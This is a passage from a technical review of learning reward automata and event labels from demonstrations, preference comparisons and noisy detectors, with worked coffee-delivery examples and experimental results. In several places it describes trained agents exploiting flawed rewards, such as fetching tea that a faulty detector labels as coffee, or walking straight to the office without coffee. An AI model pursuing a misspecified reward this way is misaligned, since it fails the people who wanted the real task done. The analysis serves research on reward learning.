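|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Pairs that must end in different nodes | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for these pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |
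| Solutions left | 36 | 36 |

With a sample of 200 candidates, 29 of 30 trials reached the correct set of solutions by length 13. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 candidates on average. Most of the active method's running time, about 2,350 seconds, went into solving the initial problem.

In their other task, a warehouse robot had to go back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off location while avoiding four dangerous cells. The solver gave one label to the pickup location, one to the drop-off location, one to the dangerous cells and one to all the other cells. All 12 solutions were renamings of the true one. Starting from histories of three steps, the active method with a sample of 100 candidates succeeded in all 15 trials by the time histories reached 12 steps, while random pairs were still almost useless at 20 steps.

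These results show that behaviour alone can determine both the labels and the automaton in a small grid, but the learner had the expert's exact action probabilities. Probabilities estimated from limited demonstrations will differ slightly by chance, and the solver would treat every such difference as proof of different nodes. Shehab and colleagues describe the method as a foundation rather than a complete practical solution.

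### Strict preferences as constraints

Comparisons can play the same role if the person judges by the value of the final node and makes no errors. Each strict preference for A over B then requires that v(A) ≠ v(B) and that node v(A) has a higher value than node v(B). This substitution follows from these assumptions, but none of the papers above tests it.

Suppose a corridor has three cells in a row: the coffee machine C, the hallway H and the office O. The robot starts in the hallway. Its trajectory H C H O delivers coffee, and the person prefers it to each of the three trajectories below. The learner is not given any information about which cell provides coffee, or that coffee matters. Assume that repeating a label has no further effect.

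| Worse trajectory | What the robot did | Labelling that the preference rules out |
|---|---|---|
| H O H O | Visited the office twice without coffee | Coffee machine and office share a label |
| H O | Went straight to the office | Coffee machine and hallway share a label |
| H C H | Collected coffee and stopped in the hallway | Office and hallway share a label |

The last column follows from the argument about same-label pairs. For example, if the coffee machine and the office had the same label, H C H O and H O H O would have identical label traces and could not end in different nodes. The three comparisons therefore force the three cells to have three different labels.

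They also rule out two nodes. With two nodes, each cell must either leave the current node unchanged or always lead to the same node, because repeating its label must have no effect. If the office always led to the same node, H C H O and H O would both end there. If the office changed nothing, H C H O would end in the same node as H C H. Both outcomes violate the constraints, so the solver has to add a third node. The automaton with *start*, *has coffee* and *done* satisfies every constraint.

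The proof of the sufficient length carries over too. Cutting out a loop doesn't change the true final node, so it doesn't change the person's preference. Therefore, if a candidate contradicts some comparison, it contradicts one between trajectories of at most |S| · u_max² steps.

An "equally good" judgment only gives the two final nodes the same value. As in REMAP, a learner that relies on comparisons can therefore tell *start* from *has coffee* only by extending both trajectories to the office. The history policy shows the difference directly, since an expert in the hallway moves towards the coffee machine in *start* and towards the office in *has coffee*.

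Comparisons can sometimes distinguish automata that demonstrations cannot. In a block-stacking example from the 2025 paper, the robot earns a reward of 1 forever if it builds two stacks in the right order without passing through a forbidden arrangement. If it does pass through that arrangement, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, all actions are equally good, so the expert chooses uniformly at random in both nodes. The history policy cannot separate the two nodes, and Shehab and colleagues found more than 1,000 automata with up to four nodes that fitted the expert's behaviour. The smallest had three nodes and merged success with failure. A single comparison between a successful and a failed run would rule out that merger if the person judges by outcome. Comparisons and demonstrations are therefore worth combining, and one solver can take both kinds of constraint.

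A designer could also choose comparisons actively, by showing people the pairs on which the candidates disagree most. However, the numbers above are discouraging, because querying 250 pairs at each length from seven to 13 steps makes 1,750 queries for a grid of 16 cells, on top of the complete policy for shorter histories. To allow for mistaken answers, the designer could weight each constraint and minimise the total weight of the violated ones. The solver would then sometimes discard a correct but unusual answer, so it would be sensible to ask the important questions more than once.

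### Why summed rewards need a different constraint

The constraint is wrong for people who judge by the total reward. Suppose the corridor robot can deliver coffee repeatedly. The true automaton has two nodes, *start* and *has coffee*, and pays 1 each time the robot reaches the office with coffee, which takes it back to *start*. Compare one delivery with two:

- H C H O ends in *start* with a total of 1.
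- H C H O H C H O ends in *start* with a total of 2.

A person who wants as many deliveries as possible prefers the second trajectory. If the learner required the two trajectories to end in different nodes, it would exclude the true automaton.

The correct constraint compares the totals. Let n_A(u, p) be the number of times trajectory A reads label p in node u, and let ρ(u, p) be the reward for doing so. A preference for A over B then means

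Σ n_A(u, p) · ρ(u, p) > Σ n_B(u, p) · ρ(u, p)

where both sums run over all nodes u and labels p. In the example, the only arrow that pays is the one for "office" in *has coffee*, so the constraint becomes 2ρ > ρ, or ρ > 0. The answer shows that a delivery is worth something, but it doesn't reveal anything about the number of nodes.

Part of the argument about labels still holds. Trajectories with identical label traces earn the same total, so a strict preference between two trajectories rules out any labelling that gives them the same trace. The preference for H C H O over H O H O therefore still proves that the coffee machine and the office have different labels. The other two arguments in the table need the further assumption that repeating a label earns nothing.

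The guarantee about length no longer holds, because cutting out a loop also removes the rewards earned in it. The search is also harder, because the constraint multiplies unknown rewards by the counts n_A(u, p), which depend on the unknown labels and nodes. A purely Boolean solver cannot handle these products directly, so the designer would need one that also does arithmetic or would have to restrict the rewards to a small set.

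An experiment by Hyde and Santos gives an idea of how much a learner loses by seeing only total rewards. In Breakfastworld, an agent cooks, eats and leaves. Cooking once gives a reward of -0.1 and leads to an undercooked meal worth 1, while cooking a second time gives a further -0.3 and leads to a meal worth 2. In one version the learner observed each reward as it occurred, and in the other it observed only the total when the agent left.

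| Task | Solving time with each reward | Solving time with totals only |
|---|---|---|
| Cook, eat, leave | 4.4 s | 1,103 s |
| Cook, eat, wash up, leave | 154 s | No stable solution in 100,000 s |

When the learner sees each reward, it can tell from the steps before the meal whether the agent cooked once or twice, which helps explain the later rewards. When it saw only total rewards, the first task required 22 trajectories instead of six. Comparisons would provide even less information, since the learner would find out that cooking twice is better (1.6 against 0.9, before the agent leaves) but not by how much.

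### What the comparisons leave open

The learner cannot infer the names of the events, even from unlimited preferences without errors. If the names "coffee" and "office" are swapped in both the labelling function and the automaton, every trajectory still ends in the same node. The patrol task had 36 correct solutions because both nodes and labels can be renamed in this way. The initial node and the label of the first cell are fixed, which leaves six ways to rename the other three nodes and six ways to rename the other three labels. A designer can recover the names by looking at a few states with each label.

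The solver also can't separate events that never change a preference. If the person doesn't care about mail, the solver can give the mail point the same label as an empty cell. The labels will still work for this person's reward, but they will be no use to someone who wants the mail delivered. In the warehouse task, giving all unimportant cells the same label is a similar simplification.

A more serious problem arises when the comparisons miss an important case. Suppose nobody has compared H C H O with the direct trajectory H O. The solver can then give the coffee machine the same label as the hallway. The good trajectory becomes "hallway, office", the double visit becomes "hallway, office, hallway, office", and the unfinished delivery becomes "hallway". An automaton that rewards reaching the office, and moves to a worthless node if the robot then leaves, fits both remaining comparisons.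 It has three nodes, like the correct one. An agent trained with this automaton would walk straight to the office without collecting coffee.

Missing comparisons also leave some arrows undetermined. None of the comparisons above shows what happens if the robot goes back to the coffee machine after delivering, so the solver may keep it in *done* or send it back to *has coffee*. Similarly, a cell that no compared trajectory enters can get any label, because this method learns each state's label separately. It would treat every new camera image as a new state. Shehab and colleagues suggest learning the labelling function from perceptual representations, possibly with pre-trained models, which would restrict the solver to labellings that treat similar images alike.

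### Counting the groundings that fit

For a known automaton, one can calculate how much ambiguity will remain even with unlimited data. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili and colleagues do this for a fixed automaton whose symbols the detector has to learn. They consider every map from the automaton's alphabet to itself. If applying a map to the symbols in every possible sequence leaves the automaton's rewards unchanged, no data from that task can show that a detector using the replaced symbols is wrong. They call such a map an *unremovable reasoning shortcut* if it changes at least one symbol.

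Take their task of visiting a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order. The alphabet also has symbols for a gem and an empty cell, which the task ignores. With five symbols, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible maps. The reward rises with each new item the agent visits, so one can count the maps that fit by hand:

1. The pickaxe, lava and door each raise the reward at the start, but a gem or an empty cell does not. A map must therefore send each of the three items to one of the three items, and the other two symbols to "gem" or "empty cell".
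2. Visiting two different items raises the reward twice, so no two items can share a symbol. This leaves 3! = 6 ways to assign the items.
3. The gem and the empty cell can each become either of their two symbols, which makes 2² = 4 ways.

Altogether, 6 · 4 = 24 maps fit, and only one is correct. Final-node comparisons lead to the same 24, even if only the completed task has value, provided people compare enough different sequences.

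Checking maps one by one against the whole automaton is slow. Umili and colleagues instead test each map on short sequences, discard it at the first difference in reward, and lengthen the sequences only where another symbol could still matter. This took an average of 0.6 seconds for their first group of tasks, compared with 435 seconds for brute force. They found an average of 27.3 maps for tasks that only require visits and 6 for tasks that also have something to avoid. Counting by hand gives the same averages for the eight tasks that Dewidar and Umili later reused. Of these, the tasks with nothing to avoid have 54 maps for two items in any order, 24 for three in any order, 27 for two in sequence, and 4 for two in sequence plus a third at any time. A forbidden item lowers the count because the detector can no longer confuse it with an empty cell.

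Whether a shortcut does harm depends on how the designer uses the detector. If the detector swaps the pickaxe and the door, an agent that has to visit all three items will still learn to do so. But if the designer reuses the detector for the task "first the pickaxe, then the door", the automaton will reward the agent for visiting them in the wrong order.

Training on both tasks from the beginning prevents this. The sequence task alone allows 27 maps, because it fixes the symbols for the pickaxe and the door but lets the lava, gem and empty cell each take any of three symbols. Only four maps fit both tasks, and they differ only in how they treat the gem and the empty cell. A designer can therefore count the maps that fit different combinations of tasks before asking anyone for comparisons, and choose a combination that leaves few. If the automaton is also unknown, all 5! = 120 renamings of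 the five symbols fit equally well when the automaton is renamed to match, so the designer will still need a few labelled examples to tell which symbol is which.

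## How detector errors change the learned automaton

A constraint solver treats every label as exact, but detectors make mistakes. Parac and colleagues warn that errors in detecting events cause a learner to infer incorrect reward machines. Even a very accurate detector can make many errors when events are rare and trajectories are long.

### How often a report of coffee is right

A detector's sensitivity is the probability that it fires when the event is present, and its specificity is the probability that it stays silent when the event is absent. Neither is the probability that a report is correct, which also depends on how common the event is. Bayes' rule gives

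P(coffee | report) = s · π / (s · π + (1 − c) · (1 − π))

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and π the share of steps at which coffee is present.

Parac and colleagues calculate how often a detector's reports are right in an OfficeWorld grid with coffee machines in 2 of its 108 cells and a detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity. If the agent spends the same time in every cell, it is at a coffee machine for 200 of 10,800 steps, and the detector reports 198 of these. It is elsewhere for the other 10,600 steps, where a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 106 false reports. So only 198 of 304 reports, or 65%, are right. The office has one cell, so an equally accurate office detector is right in 99 of 206 reports, or 48%.

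The coffee detector is far more reliable when it reports nothing, since coffee is present at only about 0.02% of those steps. Reducing false alarms therefore improves reports of a rare event more than reducing misses does. Raising the sensitivity to 100% leaves only 65% of the detector's coffee reports correct, but raising the specificity to 99.9% makes 95% of them correct.

How often a coffee report is correct also depends on where the agent goes. In the good coffee trajectory, one label in five is coffee, and in trajectories like it, 96% of coffee reports are correct. In trajectories that never go near a coffee machine, every coffee report is wrong. Coffee reports are therefore more reliable on good trajectories than on bad ones, and a comparison often pairs a good trajectory with a bad one.

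### Errors add up over a trajectory

If false alarms are independent and occur at 1% of steps, a 100-step trajectory without coffee has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of containing none. A comparison involves two trajectories, and both are free of false alarms in only 0.37² ≈ 13% of such pairs.

With a detector for each of OfficeWorld's eight propositions, instead of just one detector, about three trajectories in 10,000 have no false alarms. For 90% of trajectory pairs to have none, even a single detector could raise a false alarm no more than about once every 1,900 steps.

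Missed events are less of a problem here because a delivery contains only two events. If each lasts one step, the detector misses an event in about 2% of deliveries. When the robot waits at the machine, the detector has several chances to register the event, but these help little if something blocks the camera the whole time.

A false "coffee" label has no effect if the agent already has coffee, because the learner merges it with the first label when compressing the trace. If the agent has no coffee, the false label can make a failure look like a success. Suppose a judge compares a proper delivery with a trajectory in which the agent wanders for 100 steps without coffee and then enters the office. In 63% of such pairs, the failed trajectory gets the same trace as the delivery, ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩. The learner should learn from these comparisons that coffee matters, but most of them become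 same-label pairs.

### From a wrong label to a wrong automaton

Here c stands for coffee, o for office and d for a broken decoration, with empty labels left out. Each kind of detector error suggests a different false conclusion.

| Error | What the robot did | Label trace | What the trace suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed coffee | Delivered coffee | o | Reaching the office is enough |
| False coffee | Went to the office without coffee | co | Delivering coffee is worth nothing |
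| Missed decoration | Broke a decoration during a delivery | co | A normal delivery can be a failure |
| False decoration | Delivered coffee without breaking anything | cdo | Breaking a decoration does no harm |

When the detector misses the coffee in a delivery, the judge still prefers that delivery to a robot that stands still, so the learner receives the answer that o is better than the empty sequence ε. If no other comparison contradicts this, the smallest automaton that fits has two nodes. It moves from *start* to *done* at the office and ignores coffee. An agent trained on it walks straight to the office.

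The data may also contain a correctly labelled pair that shows co is better than o. A final-node learner can satisfy both answers by giving o a value between those of ε and co. The automaton then gives a partial reward for reaching the office empty-handed. This error is hard to notice because the automaton looks normal, and a designer might even find the partial reward sensible. If values can only be 0 or 1, no automaton fits both answers.

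When the detector falsely reports coffee on an empty-handed visit, the judge rates the visit as no better than standing still, so the learner receives co = ε. Any correctly labelled delivery that the judge prefers to standing still gives co > ε, which contradicts the first answer.

For REMAP, Hsiung and colleagues assume that the teacher's answers follow a total preorder, which is a transitive ranking that covers every pair of sequences and allows ties. A strict preference between two sequences with the same labels breaks this assumption too. One such pair among thousands of comparisons is enough to leave the solver without a solution, and adding nodes cannot fix this.

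A learner that works on uncompressed traces can sometimes still fit the preferences by adding nodes. When the detector misses the coffee in the OfficeWorld example, the good trajectory has the trace ⟨{}, {}, {}, {}, {office}⟩, and a direct walk to the office has the trace ⟨{}, {}, {office}⟩. An automaton that counts empty labels and rewards reaching the office only after at least three of them fits the judge's preference for the first trajectory. But an agent trained on it would wait one extra step in the hallway and then enter the office without coffee.

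### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose the coffee detector also fires at tea machines. If none of the recorded robots visited a tea machine, every label in the data is right, and the learner recovers the correct automaton. The robot then moves to a building where the tea machine is closer than the coffee machine. It fetches tea and takes it to the office, the automaton moves to *has coffee* and then to *done*, and the robot earns the full reward. Inspecting the automaton won't reveal the error, because "coffee, then office" is still the task the person wanted.

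If the recordings do include tea, judges who want coffee will consistently prefer the coffee deliveries, which creates same-label pairs. An exact learner then finds no solution. A learner that tolerates a few contradictions may discard these preferences and keep the automaton that rewards tea.

More recordings help against random errors. If the detector misses the coffee in 1% of deliveries, the correct labels in the other 99% can outweigh the misses. More recordings don't help with a detector that labels every tea delivery as coffee, because each new tea delivery adds another wrong label. Training an agent makes this problem worse, since the agent looks for the quickest way to earn the reward and will learn to visit the tea machine if that is closer. Random false alarms are harder to exploit. If they occur in 1% of steps, an agent would have to wait 100 steps on average for one.

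*CEDAR* (2026) handles inconsistent and systematic errors differently. A language model answers the membership queries, and the learner reconciles inconsistent answers in a stored record. To correct systematic errors, the system uses the learned automaton to act in the environment. If the automaton reaches an accepting node but the environment has not reached the goal, the trace becomes a counterexample. This check would expose the tea robot, but its trace would be co, the same as for a proper delivery. No change to the automaton can separate the two, so the designer has to repair the detector or add an event for tea.

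### Telling detector errors from human errors

A judge who clicks on the wrong video can cause the same contradictions as a detector that mislabels a video. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) defines a conflict as an answer that contradicts an earlier one in a way that no model of the target class can express. It distinguishes output noise, which changes only the answer, from input noise, where the system processes a different sequence from the one the learner sent. A judge's wrong click is output noise, while a detector error acts like input noise because the learner attaches the judge's answer to a sequence of events that did not happen.

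The usual remedy for wrong answers is to repeat each question and take a majority vote. This works well when the judge's mistakes are independent. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Repeating the question about the same video does not correct a detector error, because the judge gives the same correct answer and the detector's label is still wrong. The detector may label a new recording of the same behaviour correctly, but a systematic error will probably recur.

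Ferreira and colleagues reduce repetition by storing all observations in a tree outside the learner. After a conflict, the system keeps either the most recent answer or the most frequent one and rebuilds the learner's internal state from the tree, without repeating the tests. In their experiments, covering over 30 realistic targets and 18,000 scenarios, this approach succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the standard one. It would be less suitable for the missed coffee, because both rules discard one of the two conflicting answers, and here both answers are correct and only a label is wrong.

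The point at which a contradiction appears helps identify its cause. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the detector cannot be responsible, because the judge watched videos and never saw a label. If the answers are consistent for the videos but contradict each other once label traces replace the videos, the labels may be at fault. A single mistake by the judge can produce the same pattern when each pair is shown only once, so it makes sense to ask again before changing a detector. A mistake will usually disappear when the question is repeated, but a preference that the labels cannot explain will remain.

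*Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses two kinds of simulated judges, which differ in which answers they get wrong. The first kind follows the Bradley-Terry model and errs mainly when two trajectories have similar scores. The second flips 10% or 15% of its answers, however easy the comparison is, so no reward function can explain all of them. With judges of the first kind, a contradiction about two nearly equal deliveries is probably human inconsistency, but a contradiction about a full cup and no cup is a reason to check the detector.

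Human errors can be systematic too. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability of a wrong answer depends on the two trajectories. A judge who overlooks spills in dark videos, for instance, will give the same wrong answer every time. Asking that judge again cannot distinguish the judge's mistake from a detector error, so the designer would need a second judge or careful hand labels of the videos.

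### Rewards that shrink

Detector errors also distort the rewards, even when the learner gets the nodes and arrows right. Consider a score that is linear in one event:

G = a + g · z + e

Here z is 1 if the event happened in the trajectory and 0 otherwise, g is the event's reward, a is a constant and e is everything else that affects the score. The learner receives only the detector's report. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a reported event happened, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that an unreported event did not happen.

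Trajectories with a report have an average score of a + g · PPV, and those without one have an average of a + g · (1 − NPV). The learner estimates the event's reward from the difference:

g · PPV − g · (1 − NPV) = g · (PPV + NPV − 1)

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, writes the same factor as one minus the sum of the two shares of wrong labels, and credits it to a 1973 paper by Aigner. The factor also applies to comparisons if the learner fits differences in score to differences in the reports, using pairs of independently drawn trajectories.

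The shrinkage can be severe, for example when trajectories last 100 steps and coffee is present for at most one of them, with the same 99% detector and a true reward of 1.

| Trajectories that contain coffee | PPV | NPV | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.999 | 0.15 |

The estimate is worst for rare events, because when coffee is rare, most reports of it come from the many trajectories without coffee. Detector errors can change the ranking of tasks when they shrink the rewards for different events by different factors. Suppose people value coffee at 1 and mail at 0.8, and the mail detector is perfect. When half of the trajectories contain coffee, the learner estimates 0.60 for coffee and 0.8 for mail, so an agent that can bring only one of them brings the mail.

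The factor is only approximate for the Bradley-Terry model, which is not linear. In the 50% case with β = 1, people prefer a trajectory with a coffee report to one without in 63.9% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward of 0.57 instead of 0.60. Large rewards shrink much more. Even if people always choose the trajectory where the robot actually has coffee, they choose the one with the coffee report only 80% of the time, because so many reports are false. The estimated reward therefore cannot exceed about 1.4, however much people care about coffee.

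The formula assumes that the event is worth the same in every trajectory, that the model contains no other events, and that detector errors have nothing to do with the score once we know whether the event happened. A reward automaton usually violates the second assumption. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) derives the general form for a linear regression. If X is the matrix of true categories, X + E the matrix of reported ones and β the vector of true coefficients, the bias is

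−((X + E)ᵀ(X + E))⁻¹ (X + E)ᵀ E β

If we treat the variables in a regression as events and the coefficients as rewards, an error in detecting one event can distort the rewards of the others. In simulations, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) found that the bias from misclassifying a variable grew as that variable became more correlated with another. Coffee and office often occur together, so the learner may assign some of the reward for coffee to the office.

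Farahat measured the bias in a case where the third assumption fails. A language model labelled 35,618 job postings as remote or not, and he used the labels to estimate how much more the remote jobs paid. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it found. This made the estimated pay gap nearly 40% too low. About two-thirds of the bias came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many. More data would not have helped. In 200 full-size resamples, the 95% confidence interval never contained the corrected value.

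A coffee detector could make the same kind of error if it missed cups with lids and people liked lids because they prevent spills. Suppose half the robots deliver coffee, for an average reward of 1, and the detector misses half these deliveries but raises no false alarms. If it misses them at random, the estimated reward is 0.67. If the missed deliveries have an average reward of 1.2 and the detected ones 0.8, the estimate falls to 0.40. Checking only the reported cups would not reveal the problem, because they are all real.

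### Learners that assume there is no noise

Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, measured what happens when an L\* learner knows nothing about the errors in its data. They generated random automata with 20 to 60 nodes and had an optimised version of L\* learn them from membership queries on sequences with an average length of 99 letters. They then introduced three kinds of error:

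- With *flipped answers*, the teacher gives the wrong class for a random selection of sequences.
- With *corrupted letters*, the teacher replaces some letters at random and then classifies the altered sequence. This is closest to a detector error.
- With a *counter rule*, the teacher also accepts every sequence whose running count, a sum of numbers attached to its letters, is zero or less. These errors follow a pattern.

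The table shows how often the teacher's answers were wrong and how often the learned automaton then disagreed with the original one on a random sequence.

| Kind of error | Teacher wrong | Learned automaton wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | 1% | 12.6% |
| | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Corrupted letters | 0.92% | 5.4% |
| | 0.38% | 1.3% |
| | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Counter rule | 1.24% | 2.6% |
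| | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| | 0.025% | 0.035% |

When random errors were rare enough, the learner removed nearly all of them, but above a certain rate it made them much worse. That rate was about 0.25% for flipped answers and somewhere between 0.1% and 0.5% for corrupted letters. The two kinds of error had similar effects when they produced similar rates of wrong answers, but in long sequences even rare letter errors can produce many wrong answers. The letter error rates in the experiment ranged from 0.01% to 0.5%, so even the highest was only half the false-alarm rate of the coffee detector.

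Under the counter rule, the learned automaton was worse than the teacher at every error level, and it was very often closer to the faulty teacher than to the original automaton. Ye and colleagues explain that patterned errors, unlike random ones, follow a rule that an automaton can learn, so the learner partly reproduces them. One would expect the same from a coffee detector that fires on tea, because its errors are also patterned.

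The automata learned from noisy answers were also about twice as large as the originals on average. The learner kept finding disagreements and adding nodes, usually until it reached the researchers' limit of 250 rounds. These experiments used membership queries, whereas a comparison involves two label traces, each of which may contain errors. A similar learner that used comparisons would therefore probably tolerate even fewer errors per step.

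Noisy rewards cause the same growth. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2022) studies a mining task in which an agent finds equipment, digs up gold or platinum and takes it to market. The labels are correct, but the reward varies with the purity of the ore and the market price. Two trajectories with identical labels can therefore earn 0.95 and 1, and no ordinary reward machine can output both. Even when no such pair appears, a learner may add nodes to explain the random differences. Xu and colleagues' constraint-based learner inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time.

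Corazza and colleagues replace each fixed reward with a probability distribution. Their learner, SRMI, knows a bound ε on the noise and accepts a machine if every observed reward r satisfies

|r − μ| ≤ ε

where μ is the average reward that the machine gives for that step. It learned the mining task and also a farming task, in which the agent has to plant, water, harvest and sell in order. A simpler method that replays each trajectory and averages the rewards was slower on the mining task. On the farming task it got stuck, because the same trajectory rarely occurred often enough. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

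A tolerance like this suits rewards that vary slightly around the right value, but a detector error changes the reward for a label trace completely. If the detector misses the coffee, a successful delivery produces the trace o with a reward of 1, while a direct walk to the office produces the same trace with a reward of 0. The learner can fit both rewards only if ε is at least 0.5. But with that tolerance, a single-node automaton that outputs 0.5 at every step would fit every reward in the coffee task.

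## Inferring the automaton from uncertain labels

A learner copes better with detector errors if every label comes with a probability. It can then treat a coffee report that is right 65% of the time as a 0.65 chance of coffee instead of a fact. Parac and colleagues' Prob-IRM (Probabilistic Induction of Reward Machines) uses such probabilities to infer the automaton while an agent trains. It requires certainty about whether each episode succeeded. Comparisons don't provide this, but a learner can use them instead if it averages over the events that may have happened.

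### From detections to example traces

Prob-IRM applies Bayes' rule to each detector's output. The result is a noisy trace, which gives a probability for every proposition at every step. With 99% detectors for coffee and office, the first move of the good coffee trajectory gives

⟨{coffee: 0.0002, office: 0.0001}, {coffee: 0.65, office: 0.0001}⟩

Neither detector fired in the starting cell, and the coffee detector fired at the machine.

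The automaton learner needs definite labels, so Prob-IRM draws ten label traces from each noisy trace. At every step, it includes each proposition with the given probability, independently of the others. It then compresses the sampled traces. An alternative is to keep only the most probable label at each step and give the whole trace a single confidence. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, the first version of this work, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) found that too restrictive, because the learner would see only the most likely trace.

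Suppose the coffee report has a probability of 0.65 and the office report is certain. On average, 6.5 of the ten samples are ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ and 3.5 are ⟨{office}⟩, so the learner's input also covers the possibility that the coffee report was false. Sampling helps much less with missed events. A silent step has only a 0.0002 chance of coffee, so even over 100 silent steps, coffee appears in about 2% of the samples. If the detector misses the coffee in a real delivery, nearly all the sampled traces will lack it too.

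The learner itself is ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. The rules describe the automaton's arrows. Each distinct sampled trace becomes an example that should end in *done*, in *failed*, or in neither, depending on how the episode ended. An example also has a penalty, which is the cost of getting it wrong. ILASP minimises

total length of the rules + total penalty of the examples that the automaton gets wrong

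and the penalty of an example is

(k + 0.25 · m) / n

where k is the number of times the trace came up in sampling and n is the number of examples with the same outcome. The count m covers copies that Prob-IRM generates from the previous automaton, by listing its paths to *done* and *failed* and turning parts of these paths into traces. These copies matter because a trained agent tends to follow one good route, so new recordings contain few examples of anything else.

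To see how the penalties work, take 100 deliveries like the one above and 100 office visits without coffee, in which the coffee detector stayed silent. Ten samples from each trajectory give roughly these examples, if we count every sample and ignore previous automata:

| Trace | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨{coffee}, {office}⟩ | Success | 0.65 |
| ⟨{office}⟩ | Success | 0.35 |
| ⟨{office}⟩ | Unfinished | 1 |

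The correct automaton gets only the second example wrong and pays 0.35. A two-node automaton that rewards any office visit gets only the third wrong and pays 1. In the experiments, the penalties add up to 3,200, which would turn these costs into 560 and 1,600. The correct automaton therefore wins, although its rules are slightly longer. A learner that had to fit every example would find no solution. (The calculation leaves out the beginnings of finished traces, which Prob-IRM adds as unfinished examples.)

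### The belief over nodes

While the agent acts, uncertain labels make the current node uncertain as well, so Prob-IRM keeps a belief over nodes, q. If x_p is the probability of proposition p at this step, then the probability of a whole label L is

P(L) = Π x_p (for p in L) · Π (1 − x_p) (for p not in L)

and the new belief in node u′ is

q′(u′) = Σᵤ Σ_L q(u) · P(L) · 1[δᵘ(u, L) = u′]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Neural Reward Machines use the same calculation, except that they treat each label as one symbol.

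In the starting cell, the belief in *start* is 0.9998. At the coffee machine, the automaton moves to *has coffee* if the report is true and stays in *start* if it is false, so the belief is about 0.35 in *start* and 0.65 in *has coffee*.

The robot then reaches the office, where reports from an equally accurate detector are right only 48% of the time. The belief in *done* becomes 0.65 · 0.48 ≈ 0.31, the belief in *has coffee* falls to 0.34, and the belief in *start* stays at 0.35. The most probable node is now *start*, even though the robot delivered the coffee and both detectors reported correctly.

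The network that chooses the agent's actions receives the belief along with the agent's observations. Parac and colleagues assume a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. The agent's expected reward at each step is then the increase in belief in *done* minus the increase in belief in *failed*. Over the episode, these rewards add up to the final belief in *done* minus the final belief in *failed*, if both start at zero.

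Prob-IRM can also give extra rewards for moving to nodes that are fewer arrows away from *done*, which sped up training on the coffee task. These rewards depend on the automaton's exact structure. The handwritten coffee automaton has an arrow straight from *start* to *done*, for a step with both coffee and office, so *start* and *has coffee* are both one arrow away from *done* and the agent earns no extra reward for collecting the coffee.

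### When to learn a new automaton

With perfect labels, one wrongly predicted outcome proves that the automaton is wrong. With noisy labels, the detector may be at fault. Prob-IRM therefore measures how well the final belief fits the known outcome:

error = −ln(belief in the outcome that occurred)

The possible outcomes are success, failure and unfinished. If the episode stops at the coffee machine, both *start* and *has coffee* count as unfinished, so the error is almost zero. For the full delivery, the error is −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.16.

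Prob-IRM learns a new automaton when the average error since the last relearning exceeds a threshold, and then trains the agent from scratch. The experiments used a threshold of 0.6, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.55 in the right outcome. Even the correct automaton's average error would exceed this threshold if most episodes looked like our delivery. As safeguards, Prob-IRM waits a minimum number of episodes between relearnings and replaces the automaton only if the new one has a better ILASP score. With these safeguards, thresholds from 0 to 2 made little difference on a task with coffee and mail.

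The 2024 paper prints the opposite rule, under which the method relearns the automaton when the average error falls below the threshold. This would replace automata that predict outcomes well and keep those that predict them badly, so it is probably a mistake. The 2026 rule is the better one to use when reimplementing the method.

### OfficeWorld and WaterWorld

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM in OfficeWorld and WaterWorld. In WaterWorld, the agent is a ball that floats among twelve moving balls of six colours and observes the colour of any ball it touches. They set the *sensor confidence*, the probability that a report is correct, to 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. Sensor confidence is easy to mistake for sensitivity. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 99.5%, which is more accurate than the 99% detector in our example.

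In the main experiments, only the detector for the first event in the task was noisy, except in the task with coffee and mail, where both of those detectors were noisy. There were three baselines. ISA, the learner from *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata*, treats all labels as correct. The second baseline had a handwritten automaton and tracked its belief about which node it was in. The third used a recurrent network instead of an automaton.

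| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Matches the handwritten automaton | Good without noise, much worse with it | Never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail in any order, then office | Comparable to the handwritten automaton | Good without noise, even worse with it | Fails |
| A, B, C, D in order | Succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, weaker at 0.8 | Succeeds only without noise | Fails |
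| Red, green, blue in order | Succeeds at all levels | Good without noise, much worse with it | Much slower |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Matches the handwritten automaton | Worse with noise | Slower, but succeeds |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | Succeeds at all levels | Fails even without noise | No progress |

The comparison with ISA is strong evidence for taking noise into account, except in the last row, where ISA received all the conflicting examples of a training round at once and timed out. Parac and colleagues attribute this to their own training set-up. Prob-IRM generally needed longer than the agent with the handwritten automaton because it had to learn its automaton first.

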